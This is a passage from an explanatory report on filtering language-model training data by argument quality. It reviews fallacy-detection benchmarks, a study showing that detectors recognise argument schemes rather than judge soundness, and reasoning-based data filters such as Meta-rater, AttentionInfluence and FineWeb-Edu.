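| Reddit | 3,358 | 1,650 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CoCoLoFa | 7,706 | 3,130 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| MAFALDA | 200 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Most of the high scores come from small models trained and tested on the same collection. On LOGIC, such a model scored 0.79, while GPT-4 with the extra questions scored 0.37. The small model may have partly learned the habits of quiz writers. MAFALDA has no training set. The best model tested on it, GPT-3.5, scored 0.63 for detection, compared with 0.44 for random guessing.

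Detectors also score lower on ordinary text than on text written for a test. Yeh and colleagues had an expert label 500 reader comments from the *New York Times*, and the best detector was GPT-4o, with an F1 of 0.61. Only 52% of the comments it flagged contained a fallacy of any kind, so almost half the comments that a filter built on it removed would have contained none. The expert found many fallacies outside the eight types in CoCoLoFa. When only those eight types were counted, the best F1 was 0.34.

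### How far the labellers agree

Agreement on fallacies is higher than the kappa of 0.12 among IBM's crowd workers, but still only moderate. Helwe and colleagues report a kappa of 0.515 for the Reddit set, ranging from 0.38 to 0.64 by fallacy. The two experts who read the CoCoLoFa comments both had doctorates in linguistics and decades of experience with texts, and their average kappa was 0.47. It was 0.21 for hasty generalisation and 0.28 for the verdict that a comment contained no fallacy. Most of their disagreements were about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, which is the judgement a filter has to make, rather than which fallacy it was.

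People did somewhat better than the models on MAFALDA. Four volunteers who labelled 20 of the texts had an average F1 of 0.75 for detection against the official labels. They scored between 0.62 and 0.70 against one another's labels.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. CoCoLoFa takes its definitions from a popular website, which describes an appeal to authority as insisting that a claim is true simply because a *valid* authority said so, with no other evidence. The website's example is someone who believes in evolution because Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, says it is true. By that definition, the comment citing the climatologist is also a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy more broadly, as any argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this would make nearly every everyday argument a fallacy, including one based on a large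 medical trial, although in practice they looked for specific types of error. A rubric that asks for text "free of fallacies" therefore leaves much to the judgement of the person or model applying it.

### A test with the missing arguments

Testing whether a detector judges arguments or only recognises schemes requires sound arguments, such as the comment citing the climatologist, that use the same scheme as a fallacy. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, a September 2026 paper by Navyansh Singh, Animesh Pathak and Aarav Singh, calls these scheme-matched arguments.

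The team first checked whether the existing tests contain any scheme-matched arguments. Two annotators read 183 texts labelled "valid" or "none" in CoCoLoFa, Argotario, MAFALDA or the Reddit set, and found three. Another 95 were arguments that used none of the schemes in question, and the other 85 were questions, fragments or off-topic remarks. The count is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about which texts were scheme-matched. Even if the true figure were several times higher, a detector could still pass these tests by flagging every argument that used a familiar scheme.

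The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, it wrote two new ones of about the same length and in the same casual style:

- A *matched* argument supports the same conclusion with the same scheme, but passes the critical question.
- A *wrong-scheme* argument stays on the same topic but uses a different scheme, and is also meant to be sound.

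Suppose the original comment cites a talk-show host as evidence that glaciers are shrinking. The matched argument might cite a glaciologist instead. The wrong-scheme argument might generalise from a sample, such as a survey in which nearly all of several hundred glaciers had shrunk. A second model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that did not follow the instructions, leaving 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments for CoCoLoFa.

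The wrong-scheme arguments test whether a detector responds to the scheme. A detector might instead flag the new arguments only because a machine wrote them, or because careful writing looks suspicious next to ordinary comments. Such a detector should treat both kinds of argument alike, while one that does respond to the scheme should label them differently.

The team trained its main detector on CoCoLoFa, using ModernBERT, a small model of the kind developers use to score web pages. The detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments, but 58.9% of the matched arguments. A version trained on the Reddit set wrongly flagged 5.7% of that set's non-fallacious comments and 62.0% of the matched arguments.

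ModernBERT labelled wrong-scheme arguments with the fallacy that matches their own scheme 85.9% of the time, and with the original fallacy only 0.4% of the time. For example, it would typically label the survey of glaciers a hasty generalisation, and almost never an appeal to authority. It gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments about 41 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme ones. This is strong evidence that the detector recognises schemes very well but has learned much less about whether an argument uses its scheme properly.

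To check that the matched arguments were sound, three student volunteers judged 72 of them, and a majority accepted 67. ModernBERT still flagged 30 of the 53 accepted arguments from CoCoLoFa, or 57%. The volunteers knew which scheme and critical question each argument was supposed to satisfy, which may have made them lenient, but they also caught six or seven of the eight real fallacies that the team had planted.

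They had more doubts about appeals to authority, where they accepted seven of nine. The detector's mistakes are also easiest to defend here, because CoCoLoFa's definition of the fallacy covers people who cite real experts and give no other evidence. Some of these apparent errors may be correct applications of a bad definition, but a filter would still delete the climatologist example.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments as fallacious, far more than the matched ones, though both kinds were supposed to be sound. One reason is that a separate panel accepted only 77.5% of a sample of the wrong-scheme arguments. Another may be the prompt, which told Gemini to make the scheme easy to identify. The rate evidently depends a lot on how the arguments are written, and Singh, Pathak and Singh warn against treating 58.9%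 as the rate to expect from a detector in use.

They did look for scheme-matched arguments that real people had written. They picked out 25 promising candidates by hand, had annotators check them, and ended up with 13 confirmed cases, including the three from the first search. ModernBERT flagged seven of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the schemes and five of 85 texts that were not arguments. With so few cases, the true rate for scheme-matched arguments could be from about 29% to 77%, but it is probably higher than the rate for the others. One of the seven cited the scientific consensus on climate change, and the detector called it an appeal to majority.

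### Do large language models do better?

A developer would probably use a large language model to label the sample documents, so it matters more whether such a model makes the same mistake. Singh, Pathak and Singh gave the same arguments to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. The models had to name a fallacy from the list or answer "none", without first reasoning step by step.

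| Detector | CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Original fallacy's name: matched minus wrong-scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% | +40.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +45.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +31.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +25.5 points |

The large models flagged matched arguments only slightly more often than ordinary comments, and Qwen showed almost no difference. But the last column shows that the scheme still influenced which fallacy all of them named. Sonnet 5, the most capable model tested, was less affected than Haiku 4.5, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

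The team then asked each model only whether the argument contained a fallacy, yes or no. This time all three flagged matched arguments less often than CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments, by 7.7 points for Sonnet 5, 25.6 for Qwen and 33.2 for Haiku. The researchers explain that having to name a fallacy makes a model look for a scheme that fits, and most ordinary comments don't have one.

This helps the proposal, since a filter needs only a yes or a no. A developer who dropped the list of fallacies from the prompt might avoid removing many sound appeals to experts. But a gap of 33.2 points is possible only if Haiku flagged at least a third of the ordinary comments. Haiku may have been right about some of them, because CoCoLoFa's labels are far from perfect, but a filter that removed a third of ordinary discussion for bad logic would be very strict.

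Other evidence also suggests that language models find too many fallacies when asked to look for them. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 502 sound sentences from C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web text used for pretraining, mixed with 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately silly science questions, such as why meteors always land in craters. The models caught almost all of the silly posts, but they all flagged many of the sound sentences too.

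Models that reason at length before answering tended to be worse in this respect. Claude 3.7 flagged "If you are a beginner, it is best to begin with a flat board" as too general. The researchers suggest that a model told to look for fallacies treats the text as if it must contain one. If so, longer reasoning could give it more chances to produce a spurious objection. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less prone to this, but this is the only one of these tests that used sentences from training corpora.

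### Training detectors on look-alikes

If detectors fail because their training data lacks sound arguments that resemble fallacies, the obvious remedy is to add some. *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), part of the Touché series of competitions in automatic argument analysis, did this. It took comments from the Reddit set and included a non-fallacious comment only if its reasoning resembled a particular fallacy. Competitors could train on these comments, and then had to separate fallacious from non-fallacious ones in a held-out test.

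The official results from Touché (2026) show that distinguishing fallacies from sound arguments that resemble them is difficult but possible. The best system caught 78.3% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound arguments, for an average F1 of 0.81. The runner-up flagged fewer of both, catching 63.5% of the fallacies and wrongly flagging 12.7% of the sound arguments. The organisers' simple language-model baseline flagged 77% of the sound arguments, about the same share as it did of the fallacies, so it did no better than chance.

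These results are the best reply to the September study, because they show that a detector can separate many fallacies from sound arguments that look like them. But they may overstate how well detectors do this. The organisers selected sound arguments for their general resemblance to a fallacy, rather than constructing them to pass a specific critical question. When Singh, Pathak and Singh ran their CoCoLoFa-trained detector on Touché's sound arguments, it flagged 26.2% of them, compared with 42.9% of the matched arguments they had built from the Reddit set. The published scores also imply that only five of Touché's 118 sound test arguments rest on a source such as an expert or popular opinion, so the results provide little evidence about cases like the climatologist's.

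Touché's higher scores, of up to 0.96, don't show how well a filter would perform, because they come from "enhanced" comments that the organisers rewrote knowing the correct answers. The rewriting made the fallacies more explicit than they are on web pages. In one example, a Reddit user complains that two Hondas broke down and concludes that the brand is overrated. The enhanced version adds that every Honda ever made is exactly the same and that two cars are all the proof anyone needs. A program that only counts words scored 0.88 on the enhanced comments.

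### Asking the critical question directly

A more ambitious remedy is to make the detector ask the critical question rather than rely on it to learn the distinction from examples. In 2023, Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence wrote 14 arguments by hand, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven schemes, and found that existing detectors struggled to tell the sound arguments from the fallacious ones. Their 2025 proposal replaces the single classifier with two stages, in which models answer critical questions before reaching a verdict. Singh, Pathak and Singh point out that this requires specially annotated data and running two models on every text.

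In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on a larger scale. They broke the definitions of 232 fallacies into short yes-or-no questions and had language models work through them. Performance improved by 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4% for two OpenAI models. But every statement in the test was a fallacy, so the models got better at naming fallacies but might still mistake sound arguments for fallacies as often as before.

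Critical questions are also hard to answer from the page alone. A reader who wants to know whether a named professor is really a climatologist has to know already, look it up, or trust the page. Language models can accept what a page says too readily. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested whether fallacious arguments could make models abandon correct answers. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly, and dropped any on which a bare false claim was enough to change its answer. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer.

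On one of the four question sets, GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority in 39.2% of cases, compared with an average of 70.9% across ten kinds of fallacy. DeepSeek-V3 resisted them in 74.0% of cases and averaged 90.4%. The fallacious arguments used invented facts as well as true ones, so the models may have been persuaded by false evidence rather than bad logic. This distinction matters little for a filter, because a model that accepts invented credentials will keep pages that contain them. An overly strict model will also introduce errors, by deleting pages that cite real experts.

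Even if the labelling model answered every critical question correctly, the small classifier trained on its marks would still have to predict them from the text alone. The classifier could learn something from the difference between "Professor Lindqvist, who studies sea ice" and "Professor Lindqvist, who studies marketing", but many pages give only a name, which leaves it little to go on except the scheme. A developer could avoid this by running the large model on every document, but that would take much more compute.

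### What a filter would delete

The effect on a training corpus depends on how many of its arguments are fallacious and how many are sound but scheme-matched, and nobody has measured either for the web. The following numbers are therefore only an illustration, based on an invented mix and the error rates from the September study. According to the study, those rates do not estimate how a detector would perform in use.

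Take 1,000 arguments. Of these, 100 are fallacious, 300 are sound and scheme-matched, and 600 are sound and of other kinds. Assume that the detector catches 80% of the fallacies, and that it wrongly flags sound arguments as often as ModernBERT did:

- Fallacious: 0.80 × 100 = 80 deleted
- Sound and scheme-matched: 0.589 × 300 ≈ 177 deleted
- Sound and of other kinds: 0.166 × 600 ≈ 100 deleted

The filter deletes about 276 sound arguments (after rounding) and 80 fallacious ones, so more than three quarters of what it removes is sound.

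A supporter of filtering could reasonably reply that the filter succeeds, because it cuts the share of fallacies from 10% to about 3%. Developers already discard most of the web, so they might accept losing 31% of the sound arguments as well. The ratio of fallacies to sound arguments deleted would also improve if fallacies were more common. If half of the 1,000 arguments were fallacious, and the rest were divided between the two sound kinds as before, the filter would delete 400 fallacies and only about 154 sound arguments.

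But in the original example, the filter removes 59% of the sound arguments that match a scheme and only 17% of the others. Scheme-matched arguments therefore fall from a third of the sound arguments to a fifth. Good uses of these schemes would be rarer in the training text, and a model trained on it may learn that sensible people seldom argue that way.

A better detector would reduce this distortion. If a filter matched the best Touché system and flagged 16.9% of sound arguments regardless of scheme, it would delete about 152 of them and leave the balance between the two kinds unchanged. A filter with Sonnet 5's rates from the test in which it had to name a fallacy would delete about 257, nearly as many as one using ModernBERT, but the deletions would be spread more evenly between the two kinds.

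Appeals to experts would probably be among the first arguments a filter removed. On Argotario, Singh, Pathak and Singh's detector flagged 78.8% of the sound appeals to authority they had built from that set, compared with 11.7% of the set's own non-fallacious texts. Arguments from consequences are also at risk because they resemble slippery slopes. For example, a warning that cutting flood defences will raise insurance costs and then drive people out of a town may be well founded. Arguments from precedent similarly resemble appeals to tradition. For all three types, the argument's scheme clearly influenced the label ModernBERT assigned.

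The influence was weaker for false dilemmas and appeals to nature, and the evidence on generalisation is mixed. On Argotario, the detector flagged only three of 44 sound generalisations, fewer than expected even from ordinary text. So a filter might keep the large trial of headache patients but delete a page that cites a neurologist's advice about coffee.

The losses would fall on particular kinds of writing. Health advice often relies on what a medical body recommends, policy analysis is largely about consequences, and lawyers argue from precedent. The losses would also fall more on non-experts than on experts. A physicist can argue that carbon dioxide warms the planet by describing how the gas absorbs infrared light, but most other people have to cite an expert.

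## Meta-rater: selecting text by a reasoning score

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a large language model score documents for reasoning, trained a small classifier to copy the scores, and used the top-scoring text to train new language models from scratch. Unlike *CuraWeb* and *AutoData*, *Meta-rater* also tested the reasoning score on its own. Nobody has published a training run that used a fallacy detector as its filter, so this study is the best available evidence on how a filter of this kind would affect a model.

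Selecting text by its reasoning score helped, but no more than selecting tidy text did. The score rises with the amount and complexity of the reasoning on a page, not with the quality of the argument, so a bad argument can score highly.

### Five points for reasoning

The rubric awards up to five points, and each point builds on the ones before it:

| Point | What earns it | An example from the rubric |
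|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single causal link or simple judgement | A viewpoint with no evidence for it |
| 2 | A simple argument that stays superficial | A problem and an obvious solution, with some examples |
| 3 | Several steps and related arguments | A comparison of viewpoints |
| 4 | Many-layered reasoning and thorough analysis | The pros and cons of different solutions |
| 5 | Complex reasoning that draws on several disciplines | A complex mathematical model, or high-level strategy |

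None of the points depend on whether the premises are true or the conclusion follows from them, and an argument loses no points for a fallacy. A viewpoint with no evidence earns a point, though it would fail any test of cogency. The coffee argument would get one or two points because it is short and simple. That score seems fair, but a longer argument with the same flaw could score much higher.

In the 1870s the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that sunspots cause commercial crises. He reasoned that the sun's cycle affects the weather and therefore the harvests in India, and that poor harvests reduce Indian demand for British goods. He supported the theory with the dates of crises going back more than a century. His argument combines astronomy, farming and trade in a long chain of dependent steps, so it should earn all five points, although economists abandoned the theory long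 ago.

The omission was avoidable, since under the *CuraWeb* rubric, only text without fallacies can get the top reasoning mark. Zhuang and colleagues instead wanted text with multi-step logic that makes a reader combine information, because other researchers had found that small models improve a great deal when trained on such material. Their professionalism rubric does include accuracy, but it mainly measures how much expertise a reader needs.

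The labels also do not seem to track even the amount of reasoning very well. Among the paper's sample documents, one for each score, an advertisement for glass doors scores 1, an announcement of upcoming shows at a venue in Hull scores 3, and a review of a jazz saxophonist's debut album scores 5. The samples are excerpts, so some reasoning may come later in the documents, but an album review seems unlikely to demand the kind of analysis that the fifth point describes.

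The distribution of scores is also odd. The small classifier gave a score of 5 to about 14% of documents, but scores of 3 or 4 combined to fewer than 7%. Each point on the scale is harder to earn than the last, so one would expect fives to be the rarest.

### From the rubric to a trained model

The team chose Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as the labelling model from seven candidates because its scores for 1,000 test documents were the closest to GPT-4's. It labelled a sample of SlimPajama, an open corpus of 627 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. The paper's main text gives the sample size as 500,000 documents, but the appendix gives a million, of which 934,278 remained after cleaning.

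The team used ModernBERT to copy Llama's labels. This 149-million-parameter model was also the main fallacy detector in the September 2026 study. On documents it had not seen, its reasoning scores reached an F1 of 89.59% and an accuracy of 96.3%. These high figures measure agreement with Llama, which the team had chosen for its agreement with GPT-4. The paper reports no human ratings at any stage, so it is unknown whether Llama's labels accurately reflect reasoning.

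The team then selected 30 billion tokens by score, less than 5% of SlimPajama, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Since 14% of documents scored 5, the top score, most of the selected text probably came from those documents. Distinctions among lower scores would then hardly matter, and the selection would depend on how accurately the 5s were assigned.

The team kept the share of text from each source the same for every score it tested. Books, for example, always supplied 4.2%. This made the comparison fairer, because a model could not improve just because it was trained on more academic papers and fewer web pages. A developer who filtered without this restriction might see a different effect, partly due to the change in sources.

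Running the team's four ModernBERT raters on the corpus took slightly more computation than training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scoring adds proportionally less for bigger models, since the scores are reusable and the corpus does not grow with the model. For a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, all the scoring took about 17% as much computation as the training.

### How much the reasoning score helped

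Zhuang and colleagues compared their scores with several older ones, including FineWeb-Edu's score for educational value and four scores from QuRating, a set of raters trained on a language model's choices between pairs of texts. The table shows the average results on eight multiple-choice tests for models trained on some of the text selections. All the models had 1.3 billion parameters, and all but one were trained on 30 billion tokens.

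| How the team selected the text | Average score (%) | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.78 | – |
| Professionalism | 45.26 | +1.48 |
| Reasoning | 45.28 | +1.50 |
| Cleanliness | 45.68 | +1.90 |
| At random, with 60 billion tokens | 45.70 | +1.92 |
| Educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | 45.76 | +1.98 |
| Writing style (QuRating) | 45.83 | +2.05 |
| Readability | 45.89 | +2.11 |
| Facts and trivia (QuRating) | 46.05 | +2.27 |
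| Educational value (QuRating) | 46.16 | +2.38 |
| All 25 scores combined | 47.01 | +3.23 |

Selecting for reasoning beat random selection by 1.50 points when the models saw the same amount of text, but doubling the amount of random text helped more. Of the nine scores of this kind that the team tested alone, reasoning came eighth. The cleanliness score, which mostly checks for complete sentences, correct formatting and the absence of adverts and links, did 0.4 points better than reasoning. That gap may be chance, because the paper gives one result per method and no error bars. Even so, these results are no evidence that reasoning is especially valuable to select for.

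The best result came from combining 25 scores. Besides the scores from trained models, these included eleven simple counts, such as the number of sentences, and three measures of how closely a document's wording resembles that of books, Wikipedia or mathematical text. The combined score of a document *x* is a weighted sum,

*Q*(*x*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₂₅*Q*₂₅(*x*)

where each *Q*ⱼ is one of the scores and each *w*ⱼ is its weight. To find good weights, the team drew 256 random sets of them, selected text with each set, and trained a tiny model of 18 million parameters on each selection. It recorded how well each tiny model predicted held-out text. A regression model then learned to forecast that result from the weights, and the team searched for the weights with the best forecast.

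Reasoning received a weight of 4.44%, thirteenth of the 25 and close to the 4% that each score would have if all counted equally. The share of "words" that contain no letters received a higher weight, 4.93%. However, these weights are a poor guide to the value of a score by itself. QuRating's writing style score received the lowest weight, 0.05%, although selecting by it alone gained 2.05 points, perhaps because it added little that the other scores did not already cover. The team did not test the combination without the reasoning score, so how much reasoning contributed to the 3.23 points is unknown.

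The search also rewarded only how well models predicted held-out text, as in *AutoData*. There is no obvious reason why training on sound arguments would improve those predictions more than training on unsound arguments about the same subjects.

Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest some caution about skipping the search and simply adding an argument-quality score to a few existing ones. When they took a plain average of their own four scores, the gain over random selection fell to 0.35 points, well below the gain from any one of them alone.

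The combined method also improved larger models, by 1.73 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 3.12 points at 7.2 billion. The team did not test the reasoning score alone at either size.

### What the tests could detect

The eight tests cover general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. More than 60% of the improvement from the reasoning score came from two of them, the easy and hard halves of ARC, a collection of school science questions. Scores rose by 4.30 points on the easy half and 3.24 on the hard half. They rose by 0.08 points on a test about everyday social situations and by about half a point on each of the two reading tests.

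One plausible explanation is that pages with several steps of reasoning are more often about science, so the model learned more scientific facts. If so, a filter for scientific topics might have worked as well. The paper does not test this, but the pattern fits a gain in knowledge better than a gain in general reasoning ability.

None of the eight tests is designed to measure whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one. A model that had absorbed Jevons's theory along with some correct physics could do well on all of them. The models were also very small. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions with four options each, models with 1.3 billion parameters answered about 26% of questions correctly, whether their training text was selected at random or by the full combination of scores. Guessing would give 25%. Models this weak are poor subjects for an experiment on argument. The study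 therefore shows that a developer can select text by a reasoning score without harming a small model, but not how doing so affects the quality of the model's arguments.

### Finding reasoning without a rubric

Scores based on a rubric reflect the preferences of the people who wrote it and of the model that applies it. In *AttentionInfluence*, Hua, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tried to avoid using a rubric. They scored each text by how much a small language model relies on certain internal parts to predict that text.

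Those parts are attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word when it predicts the next one. Some of them, known as retrieval heads, find a passage earlier in the text and copy from it. To identify them, the team gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters 800 lookup exercises. Each contained a list of random codes paired with sentences, and the model had to reproduce the sentence that belonged to a given code. The researchers ranked the heads by how much of this copying they did, took the top 5%, and disabled them by making them attend equally to every word. Then they measured how much worse the model predicted each document:

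score = (loss with the heads disabled − normal loss) / normal loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. If disabling the heads raises a document's loss from 2.0 to 2.5, the document scores 0.25.

Some evidence links these heads with reasoning. Disabling them cut the small model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 18.2% to 0.7%, while disabling randomly chosen other heads cut it only to 12.7%. But disabling them also destroyed the model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Researchers usually include such examples when they give these tests, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with mathematics.

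A document scores high when its later words depend heavily on particular earlier ones. A proof has this property because it keeps referring back to its assumptions. A conspiracy theory with a fixed cast of characters presumably has it too, and perhaps a page that merely repeats itself does as well. The method avoids the quirks of a rubric but, like a rubric, doesn't directly measure whether a conclusion follows.

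Hua and colleagues also used the score to repeat text without removing any. They added the top-scoring fifth of a 241-billion-token corpus to the full corpus, so that a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the high-scoring text more often. The model averaged 45.26% across a wide range of tests, compared with 44.51% for the same model trained on the corpus alone. It did better on GSM8K (23.7% against 21.0%) and on a programming test (26.6% against 23.0%), and worse on WinoGrande, a test of common sense (68.0% against 70.2%).

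The method was much better at finding reasoning in some kinds of text than in others. The team asked GPT-4o whether samples of the selected documents, and of documents with high FineWeb-Edu scores, contained explicit or implicit chains of logical reasoning. The table gives the share in which GPT-4o found them.

| Kind of text | Selected by AttentionInfluence | Selected by FineWeb-Edu score |
|---|---|---|
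| Mathematical web pages | 88% | 52% |
| Python code | 87% | 76% |
| Synthetic textbooks and articles | 80% | 87% |
| Educational web pages | 49% | 52% |

The educational web pages are the closest of the four to everyday argument, and the method did no better on them than a score that was not designed to find reasoning. A version that selected text with a larger model reached 58% on those pages. That figure counts both valid and invalid chains of reasoning, because GPT-4o was asked only whether a chain was present.

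### A label for reasoning, and its cue words

Idahl and colleagues wrote a much more detailed rubric. Their label for reasoning has five levels, from "none" to "analytical". The top level requires a multi-step argument with intermediate claims, and the description mentions considering several perspectives and drawing conclusions from evidence. This is closer to cogency than anything in Meta-rater's reasoning rubric, but theirs still doesn't include a check that the evidence supports the conclusion.

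It does contain rules of thumb for finding reasoning quickly. One is to count words such as "because", "therefore" and "hence". A text with five or more per thousand tokens (roughly 750 English words) is placed on at least the second-highest level, "explanatory". An astrologer can supply two of the five in one sentence by writing that readers will lose money because Saturn is in their second house and should therefore put off large purchases.

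The rubric does cover circular reasoning, but as a kind of repetition in the part on information density, so an argument that assumes its own conclusion would lose marks for padding.

Selecting by this label would also change where the text comes from. In collections of German text, Idahl and colleagues found about twelve times as much "analytical" content in PDF files as in ordinary web pages. PDFs are the usual format for reports and academic papers, so a strict filter would favour the institutions that publish them over people who argue on forums. As of February 2026, the team had not trained a model on text filtered by any of its labels, and had tested the labels only by measuring their agreement with another language model, Gemini-3-Pro.

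Other developers define reasoning by subject matter. In *InfiR*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) wanted "reasoning-oriented" text for a one-billion-parameter model. They started largely from mathematical web pages and programming questions, and trained simple classifiers to find similar text. They checked whether reasoning was correct only in the synthetic part of their data, by running the code and having another model rate the other answers. Running a program shows definitively whether it works, but there is no equivalent test for the argument in a blog post about rent control.

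### Teaching reasoning early

Meta-rater tested its models straight after pretraining, but developers tune a model extensively before anyone uses it. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) followed the effect of reasoning data through those later stages. The team, mostly from NVIDIA, trained four models of eight billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One used only a general corpus. For the other three, a fifth of the text was questions with worked answers. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on more worked answers and put two through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers.

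At the end, the model with early reasoning data averaged 56.7% on tests of mathematics, science and code, and the model without it averaged 37.9%. The "19% average gain" in the paper's summary is this difference in percentage points. With twice as much fine-tuning, the model without early reasoning data reached 34.0%, still below the 37.3% that the weakest of the other three models scored at the same stage.

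So what a model reads during pretraining matters a great deal, which supports the general idea behind the proposal. But the kind of reasoning data that helped most depended on the stage. Straight after pretraining, the model given a large and varied collection averaged 64.1%, while the one given a small, high-quality collection averaged 55.0%, only slightly above the 52.7% of the model given neither. In fine-tuning the order reversed, with models tuned on the small collection averaging 45.0% and models tuned on the larger ones about 31%. Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining benefits most from diverse patterns of reasoning, and fine-tuning from quality.

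If this also holds for arguments, a strict argument-quality filter would narrow the range of reasoning during pretraining, when variety helps most. A developer would do better to save the carefully chosen arguments for fine-tuning.

However, the experiment does not separate diversity from quantity. The varied collection had 336 billion tokens, while the small one had 1.2 million examples averaging just over 10,000 tokens each, or about 12 billion in total. To fill a fifth of a trillion-token training run, the model would have had to read the small collection around 16 times, and this repetition could explain part of the poor results.

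"Quality" also has a particular meaning here, since the small collection consisted of long, step-by-step answers from strong models, while answers in the varied one averaged about 550 tokens. In one comparison, the team kept only the varied collection's answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the total. Fine-tuning on these raised the average score from 32.8% to 42.7%. The team selected by length alone, so the gain is weak evidence about whether models learn better from sound reasoning than from unsound reasoning. The long answers were also more often about mathematics, where most of the improvement came.

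The results also have limited relevance to everyday argument, because mathematics and code made up 73% of the varied collection. Little of what the model learned from this material carried over to ordinary prose. Adding the collection to pretraining raised the average score on mathematics by 28 points, but raised the average on four tests of common sense and reading by less than one point.

One of the findings was that adding the small collection to the varied one made almost no difference straight after pretraining, with averages of 64.07% and 64.09%. After fine-tuning, however, the model trained on both was 4.25 points ahead. Meta-rater tested its models too early to detect such a delayed benefit, so selecting text by its reasoning score may improve a finished model by more than 1.50 points. An argument-quality filter would need testing both after pretraining and after fine-tuning.

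### Learning from wrong answers

If long answers help whether or not anyone has checked them, correctness may matter less than supporters of the proposal assume. Two experiments from 2025 tested this in mathematics. In one, reported in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, a model trained only on solutions with wrong answers did almost as well as one trained on correct solutions.

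In the other, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They first trained a model on sample solutions that displayed useful habits, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that fails, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Models first trained on wrong solutions improved about as much as those first trained on correct ones, as long as the solutions displayed the habits.

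These results are evidence against deleting every text with a false conclusion. Someone who tries an approach, notices that it fails and tries another demonstrates something useful even if the final answer is wrong. The results also make it seem less like a mistake that Meta-rater's reasoning score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. If the aim is a model that solves problems, selecting text by how much reasoning it shows may capture a good part of what matters.

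But the experiments do not carry over easily to arguments on the web. Gandhi and colleagues trained the model on wrong solutions and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, so the model had a chance to unlearn any errors it had copied. This worked because a computer can check the answer to a puzzle. Most everyday arguments can't be checked this way, so a bad habit picked up in pretraining could survive. Akter and colleagues also note that this line of work used small datasets and narrow tasks.

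The errors are probably different too. Most steps in a wrong solution may be correct, but the coffee argument's only step is faulty, so it has no correct steps to learn from. A model might therefore learn much less from fallacies than from failed solutions, or learn the wrong thing.

Finally, both experiments measured whether models could solve new problems, but not which claims they absorbed from the training text. This hardly matters when fine-tuning on puzzles, because remembering a wrong answer to an invented problem does little harm. But a model that read Jevons during pretraining might learn both how to connect evidence from several fields and his false claim that sunspots cause recessions.

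A direct test would pretrain one model on mostly sound everyday arguments and another on mostly fallacious ones, matched for length, complexity and subject. It would then compare how the models argue and what they assert. No one appears to have published such an experiment as of December 2026.

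## FineWeb-Edu: how a labelling model's preferences pass into a corpus

A developer who wanted to filter text by argument quality would probably copy the method behind FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages that the AI company Hugging Face filtered for educational value and released in 2024. Models trained on it did so much better on exam-style tests that other teams adopted the method. But rewording a page to sound like Wikipedia also raises its score, and a filter for arguments could easily have the same flaw.

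### A rubric, a labelling model and a threshold

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from FineWeb, a general corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B score 460,000 of its pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren. The rubric is additive, so the model considers five criteria in turn and adds a point for each one that the page meets. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the full text, which comes to roughly this:

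| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts |
| 2 | Material relevant to education, though it may be superficial or disorganised |
| 3 | Coherent text that suits teaching and introduces key concepts from the school curriculum |
| 4 | Something like a textbook chapter, in a clear and consistent style, and not too advanced |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning, in a style that is easy to follow |

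Four of the five descriptions mention how well the page is written or organised, and only the last mentions reasoning. None requires the page to be accurate, so a clear lesson claiming that sunspots cause recessions could earn several points.

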